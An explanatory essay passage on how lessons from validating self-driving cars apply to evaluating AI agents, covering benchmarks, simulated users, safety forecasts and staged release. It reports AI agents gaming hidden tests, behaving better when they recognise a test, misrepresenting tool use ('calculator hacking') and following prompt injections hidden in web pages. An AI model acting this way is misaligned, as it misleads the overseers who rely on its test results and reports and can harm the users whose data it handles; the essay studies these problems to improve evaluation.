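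People's opinions are also an imperfect standard. A customer may be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids, and the grader would be right to fail an agent that gave it. The participants were also playing a role and had no money of their own at stake.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found another case of errors that cancel in the average. They chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks that the agent, GPT-4o, never completed with a simulated customer to tasks that it always completed. Its average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, about 5 points lower, but the gap at each level averaged 15 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulated customer. On tasks where it succeeded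 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it five times out of five. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five attempts about a third of the time by chance, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. This cannot explain why the agent did worse with people at the 60% level, though each level had only three tasks.

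The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A company relying on the simulated score would overlook the customers its agent served worst.

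### Whether the higher-scoring agent is the better one

If scores are too high by a similar amount for every agent, a buyer could still use them to choose between agents. Cognition published results for eight models, each at its best setting, on two versions of FrontierCode.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (rank) | FrontierCode 2.0 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1) | 45.5% (1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2) | 42.8% (2) |
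| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3) | 23.9% (6) |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4) | 28.6% (3) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5) | 26.3% (4) |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6) | 24.3% (5) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7) | 17.7% (8) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8) | 19.3% (7) |

The rank correlation between the older and newer versions of the benchmark is 0.83, high but slightly lower than the 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Without the top two models, it falls to 0.6. SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth because it lost more than half its score when the tasks became larger and the criteria stricter. The gaps between models' scores changed even more than their ranks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.2 times as much as Kimi K3 on the older version and 2.6 times as much on the newer one, so a buyer can't use either ratio to judge how much more useful the better model would be.

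The same company made both versions with similar methods, so their agreement doesn't show that either matches real work. METR's maintainer reviews provide some evidence about that. More of Claude Opus 4's patches passed the automatic tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the share that maintainers would have merged was hardly higher. Many patches had gone from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. A buyer who looked only at the test scores would have expected a bigger improvement. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, and its sample of five models is too small to show how often benchmarks would rank them in the wrong order.

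The studies with real customers don't show whether simulated customers rank customer service agents correctly, because their main comparisons kept the agent the same and changed the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o's success rate on all 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another. If two companies each test their own agent with a different simulated customer, that choice alone could give one agent a nine-point lead and put the two in the wrong order. To check the rankings, researchers would need to test several agents with both real and simulated customers.

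### Forecasts from replayed conversations

A high success rate does not show how often an agent will do something harmful. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast rates of bad behaviour directly. The researchers took real users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off before a reply, and had the new model write that reply. They counted how often the replies contained each kind of misbehaviour and compared those rates with the rates after release.

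The method resembles log replay in a driving simulator. The user's messages are real, but the user wrote them in response to the old model. If the new model would have taken the conversation in a different direction, the replay doesn't show it. The researchers could estimate this error after release by running the new model on conversations that users had started with that model.

The study covers 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates from the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers made the predictions for the first two releases afterwards, but made those for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcome, a kind of test that Waymo's crash estimates never had.

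The replays predicted rates of misbehaviour better than simply assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, hardly more than half. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This difference is partly to be expected, since an assumption of no change is hard to beat when little changes. The overall result still matters because a developer does not know in advance which categories will change. The replays are useful mainly for predicting large changes, which are also the ones a developer most needs to know about.

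These predictions can still miss a large change. With GPT-5.4, a misbehaviour that the study calls "calculator hacking" occurred at 21 times the predicted rate.

Rare behaviour in AI agents is as hard to measure as deaths on the road. If a developer replays 100,000 conversations and finds no case of some dangerous behaviour, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 33,000. At that limit, a billion conversations would include about 30,000 cases.

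A rate of misbehaviour also doesn't show how often an agent causes harm. The same false statement may be harmless in one conversation and lead to a wrong medical decision in another, and an agent with access to a company's computers can do more damage than one that only writes replies. Incident reports can show which kinds of harm are possible, but they can't provide a rate unless developers also publish how many tasks the agents carried out, just as calculating Cruise's crash rate required its mileage. No study described so far compares a benchmark score with how often people or companies were harmed.

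### When a model recognises the test

A language model may recognize that it is being tested, which is a problem for agent benchmarks but mostly not for driving simulators. Driving software may respond differently to artificial images, but it does not recognize that it is being assessed. When GPT-5.2 worked on the SWE-bench problem with the half-remembered parameter, its reasoning included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior," and it then wrote code to satisfy those tests.

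In that case, recognising the test affected only a coding score, but it matters more in a safety test. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 2% of tasks when it believes the work is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, a developer who runs 1,000 of them will find about 2 deletions, a rate of 0.2%, which is a tenth of the rate in use.

The next version might recognise 95% of tests and behave exactly as before in real work. The developer would then find about one deletion in 1,000 tests, and the new version would seem twice as safe. The developer therefore cannot tell from a falling rate of bad behaviour alone whether the agent has improved or has only become better at spotting tests.

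Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, and some models may behave well both in tests and in real use. A developer can look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning and compare runs with and without such mentions, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote the messages. Tests of an agent with tools are harder to disguise, since the developer also has to imitate the files, websites and other programs the agent would find in a real workplace, and any of these can reveal the test.

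## What the driving record implies for judging AI agents ready to deploy

Some people who have worked on self-driving cars expect AI agents to need similar proof. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a perfect Waymo ride around 2014 had made him think the product was close. More than a decade later, he considered the work far from finished. He calls this slow progress a "march of nines", in which improving reliability from 90% to 99% takes as much work as improving it from 99% to 99.9%.

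Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses that can fail in unfamiliar conditions. She wants regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems in general and to issue permits based on those boundaries.

### What 500 faultless runs prove

Suppose an agent completes 500 benchmark tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance is:

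(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

As with miles driven without a death, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.6%. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, up to 6,000 could fail.

| Success rate to show | Faultless runs needed | Failures still possible in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
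| 99.99% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | 10 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as many tests to prove, even if it takes no more work to achieve than the last. Agents can be tested faster than cars because a developer can run many copies at once. A thousand copies that each finish a task in ten minutes would complete 300,000 runs in about 50 hours.

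The 0.6% limit holds only if the 500 tasks are a random sample of real work and the results are independent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times. A developer that did the same with 100 tasks would have 500 runs but perhaps only 100 independent results, because an agent that misreads a task may misread it every time. The limit could then be as high as 3%. Running each task only once can also mislead. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another.

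A system that makes no errors in one test may still make them on new tasks. In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a small language model proposed plans and a separate checker decided which to release. The main experiment had no false releases. When the researchers applied the same method to 252 new tasks, one of the 146 released plans was a false release. That error triggered a stopping rule they had set in advance, and they paused the campaign.

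### Frequency and severity

Most of the 6,000 failures might be harmless. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a heavy tail, in which most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. A failure rate therefore has to be broken down by severity, as Waymo did with its predicted collision rate.

Combining frequency and severity in one number can hide the danger again. Rabanser and colleagues give a minor rule violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1, then calculate:

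safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of a violation)

An agent that makes a minor error in 4% of tasks can get the same safety score as one that deletes a customer's records in 1%. If the score is 1 minus frequency times severity, and the severities are 0.25 and 1, both agents score 0.99, although almost any company would prefer the first. CARLA's old formula likewise gave a score of 42 to both a car that crashed and one that stopped early. Rabanser and colleagues reduce the problem by also reporting frequency and severity separately. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, where a 1% chance of catastrophe would hardly show.

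Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) instead propose pass-or-fail conditions in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft published by the non-profit MLCommons. A bank would issue a document called a profile for each agent it uses. If an agent failed a safety condition, the bank couldn't issue the profile, however well the agent performed on average.

A ranking, like an average, is not enough to predict how often an agent will fail in a customer's own use. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in browsing and workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. This helps a customer choose between the two models. To predict the number of unauthorised transactions in a year, the customer would also need to know how often its own tasks give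 the model an opportunity to make one.

### The same task in the benchmark and in use

Paired tests can show how far to trust a benchmark score. Suppose a shop's agent handles 200 real customer requests, with an employee approving every refund, and then handles the same requests again in a benchmark copy of the shop's systems.

| | Succeeded in use | Failed in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark | 125 | 15 | 140 |
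| Failed the benchmark | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Of the 140 benchmark passes, 15 (11%) failed in use, even though the benchmark score of 70% is only slightly higher than the real success rate of 65%. Engineers should examine those 15 cases individually, because some may be harmless misunderstandings and others may have sent money to the wrong person.

The correlation between the two sets of results is 0.78. If the shop runs 5,000 similar requests in the benchmark alone and applies the correction that Sim2Val used for driving, the margin of error on the real success rate falls from 6.6 percentage points to about 4.3. Without the benchmark, the shop would have to supervise 478 requests instead of 200 to get the same precision.

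As with crashes in driving, the extra benchmark runs do not help estimate how often rare disasters happen. If none of the 200 supervised requests exposed a customer's bank details, the shop can be 95% confident only that such leaks occur in fewer than 1.5% of requests. Another 5,000 benchmark runs would not change that limit.

Supervision can also distort the real results, as safety drivers did with disengagements and crashes. If an employee corrects a refund before approving it, the log should keep the agent's original proposal so that the correction isn't credited to the agent. Hsu and colleagues warn that reviewers can start approving everything without reading it. They suggest occasionally inserting wrong but harmless proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

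The nearest existing test of this kind is OpenAI's study of replayed conversations. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers reran the model on conversations people had had with it, then compared how often it misbehaved in the replays and in real use. Because the conversations matched, any large difference had to come from the test environment.

This comparison suggested that the test environment caused most of the 21-fold error for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect test environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real service. Engineers at driving companies described a similar problem, in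 which the neural network in the simulator differs slightly from the one in the car.

### An operating domain for an agent

The results would not apply if the shop gave the agent access to payroll. An agent's score, like a robotaxi's, therefore needs to come with the conditions under which it applies. The table gives an invented example.

| What to specify | Robotaxi | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
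| Setting | Streets, speeds and weather | Online orders in two countries, in English or Spanish |
| Permitted actions | Drive, wait and pull over | Read orders, write to customers and refund up to $200 |
| Prohibited actions | Enter a motorway | Change bank details or create other agents |
| Human help | A remote assistant advises when the car asks | An employee approves refunds above $50 |
| Response at the boundary | Stop somewhere safe | Leave the order unchanged and pass it to an employee |
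| Changes that require a new assessment | New software or sensors | A new model, a new tool or wider access |

Hsu and colleagues borrow the idea of an operating domain from driving, but consider it insufficient alone because agents can take a far wider range of actions than a car. Their profile of an agent also states how independently it works, what it may and may not do, and what controls apply to it. They divide actions into 12 classes, from reading records to moving money and creating other agents. Judged only by the class of its actions, an agent that reads files without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with a click.

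*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents built on language models, in which all guarantees lapse outside the operating domain and the system falls back to a safe state. Recognizing when it has left the domain and reaching a safe state are both harder for a refund agent than for a car. A car can compare its position with a map, but a conversation about a late parcel can gradually turn into a legal dispute. Stopping may also be unsafe, since an agent that halts after taking money from one account but before paying it into another has made things worse. It therefore needs a way to reverse the withdrawal.

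The most dependable limits on an AI agent are technical. An agent without the password for the bank details cannot change them, even if it misunderstands its instructions. Written rules have to cover the rest, but like lists of driving scenarios, they leave out situations that nobody thought of.

The boundary also has to cover the agent's version and settings. Under the draft, changing the model in a way that could alter the agent's behaviour would normally void the profile. Many banks build their agents on a shared platform, where one mistake, such as a template that grants too much access, appears in every agent. Waymo's school bus fault spread through its fleet in the same way. Hsu and colleagues want each platform to have its own profile, and if a platform breached the limits in that profile, the profiles of all the agents built on it would be void too.

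### Release in stages, with a prediction

Waymo limits the mileage of new releases, and a developer could similarly limit an agent's tasks. The agent might start by proposing actions while employees do the work, then act with approval for each step, and finally complete a limited number of tasks alone, beginning with those easiest to undo. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use.

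Before each stage, the developer would record how many incidents it expects and how many would make it stop. For example, if it predicts one serious incident per 100,000 tasks and allows 300,000 tasks, it would expect three incidents and might decide to stop at eight.

| True rate compared with the prediction | Expected incidents | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 3 | 1% |
| Twice as high | 6 | 26% |
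| Five times as high | 15 | 98% |

This stage would probably catch a large error in the prediction but miss a doubling of the risk, which would take more tasks to detect. The developer must decide in advance what counts as a serious incident, because otherwise it could reclassify the eighth incident as minor.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a small example of this discipline. The developers of a program that monitors an agent system wanted to let it raise real alarms after a silent trial. They registered the conditions for allowing this before they looked at the trial data, committed to a method of analysis and disclosed any later changes. In the process, they removed one recurring false alarm and found two faults in how they had installed the program.

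OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a larger example. The researchers fixed them before seeing the outcomes, so they are a fair test of the method. But the forecasts included a correction to the method made after the model's release, so in that form they could not have informed the decision to release it. The team had also registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat an assumption of no change, and reported that the results did not support it.

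OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases studied, which would be accurate enough to be useful for planning. But the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and for catastrophic behaviour even that rate could be far too high.

### What counts as an agent's mile

A developer can compare predictions with results only if it counts how much the agent does. Incidents per task are easy for a customer to understand, but a task may be a single database query or a week of programming, so a company could improve its rate by dividing long tasks into short ones.

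Counting actions instead, such as each file read or payment made, would prevent this. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes basing regulation on sequences of autonomous actions, which it notes can be measured without observing their effects on the world. But the number of actions alone is a poor guide to danger, since sending one email can do more harm than reading a thousand files.

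The type of action matters for AI agents as much as the type of road does for cars. Suppose two agents each take a million actions. Agent A makes 10,000 payments and gets 20 wrong, while Agent B makes 100,000 payments and gets 50 wrong. Agent A makes fewer wrong payments per million actions, but it gets 2 in every 1,000 payments wrong, compared with 0.5 for Agent B.

The best equivalent of a driverless mile is probably a consequential action that no person approved, counted separately for each class of action. For example, a developer would report wrong payments per million payments that no person approved, and lost files per million such deletions. The developer could also report incidents per task as a summary for customers.

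Agents keep detailed logs, so their actions should be easy to count. Harm is harder to count because a company may not find a wrong payment for months, if ever, whereas a crash is obvious immediately. The developer would need to check a random sample of completed tasks as well as wait for complaints.

### Where the comparison fails

In a discussion with Patel, Karpathy argued that mistakes in serious software can do as much harm as mistakes in driving, because a security flaw can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He made an exception for much casual programming with AI. Patel noted that people often attribute the slow arrival of self-driving cars to the harm a failure can cause, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues add that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a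 person checks its work. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

Patel also objected that self-driving car developers spent much of their time on perception and common sense, which language models already have. Giving an agent a new job might then be like moving a working robotaxi to another city. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because he still saw many gaps in the models' abilities. Agents have improved quickly since that conversation, which supports Patel on the pace of progress. But this rapid improvement also means that evidence becomes outdated sooner, because each new model needs new paired tests.

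Karpathy accepted that software is much easier to copy and change than anything physical, which also helps testers. They can run an agent on a copy of a database, restore the original after a mistake and replay the same task on the next version. Nobody can repeat a road crash this way. The advantage ends when the agent sends money or private data to someone outside, because restoring a backup doesn't undo the transfer.

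Agents are also harder to judge because language models can often recognise a test, which driving software doesn't normally do. Manufacturers can build a vehicle to do so, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust on real roads. Paired tests could expose an agent that behaves differently in tests, provided that the supervised work doesn't look like a test. Volkswagen designed its software to behave this way, but a model may learn to do so without anyone intending it.

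Agents also face people who want them to fail. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Suppose one such instruction makes an agent reveal passwords, and only one page in a million contains it. Tests on ordinary pages would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers it can put it on thousands of pages within a day. Last month's failure rate would then not predict next month's. Human drivers occasionally provoke robotaxis, but they risk being hurt and can affect only one car at a time.

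Most of the work AI agents do has no settled human benchmark. Police and insurers record crashes, but few companies publish how often employees pay the wrong supplier or delete the wrong file. The meaning of safety also varies. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, the aviation safety researcher Mykel Kochenderfer says that safety in driving means not hitting things, whereas a chat agent should explain how flint makes a spark but not how to build a bomb. Even in driving, the comparison with humans is disputed. Koopman considers Waymo's safety claims overstated and says that, even if they are true, they do not apply to other companies. Similarly, one developer's good record with agents would prove little about another's.

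The methods are still of some use despite these differences. *Human–AI Safety* (2024) points out that engineers in aviation, robotics and driving already have ways to model how a system's decisions change its surroundings, including the people in them, and that worries about generative AI are not unique to it. Koopman made a narrower comparison at a conference in June 2026, using robotaxis as an example for other AI that acts in the physical world, such as household robots and medical devices (James, 2026). Extending his comparison to an agent that works only with software requires adjusting for test recognition, attackers and missing benchmarks.

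### Practice in 2026

Laboratories already follow some of these practices. OpenAI records forecasts and checks them after release. It has also begun to simulate the tools that agents use, so it can test a new model without giving it access to live systems. It used about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents and had a second language model simulate each tool's replies.

At first, a model comparing real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could use the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network access. A convincing record can still be wrong, as Urtasun argued about driving simulators. More useful evidence came from running GPT-5.4 on its own past work, where simulated rates of misbehaviour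 were close to the real ones.

OpenAI also monitors all work in which customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra use tools. This monitoring could provide the incident and task counts needed to calculate an incident rate, although OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some companies have their own checks on agents. According to Hsu and colleagues, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week after human review, though that count does not show how careful the review is. The bank BNY has a release-approval process for its agent platform, on which 20,000 employees are building agents.

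Independent checks are less developed. The MLCommons draft has three levels of evidence: the bank's own description of the agent, tests by the bank, and the same tests by an outside assessor. A separate benchmark with hidden, changing tasks would allow comparisons between banks, but it would resemble each bank's real systems less closely. The draft is still a proposal, and who would qualify as an assessor is undecided.

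Regulators have not filled the gap. In April 2026, US federal banking agencies left generative AI and agents out of their guidance on managing model risk, and referred banks to their broader risk-management practices. Hsu and colleagues also criticise the EU's AI Act for requiring human oversight of high-risk systems without defining degrees of autonomy. A bank could meet such a requirement by having an employee approve every payment, even if the employee spent no more than a second on each.
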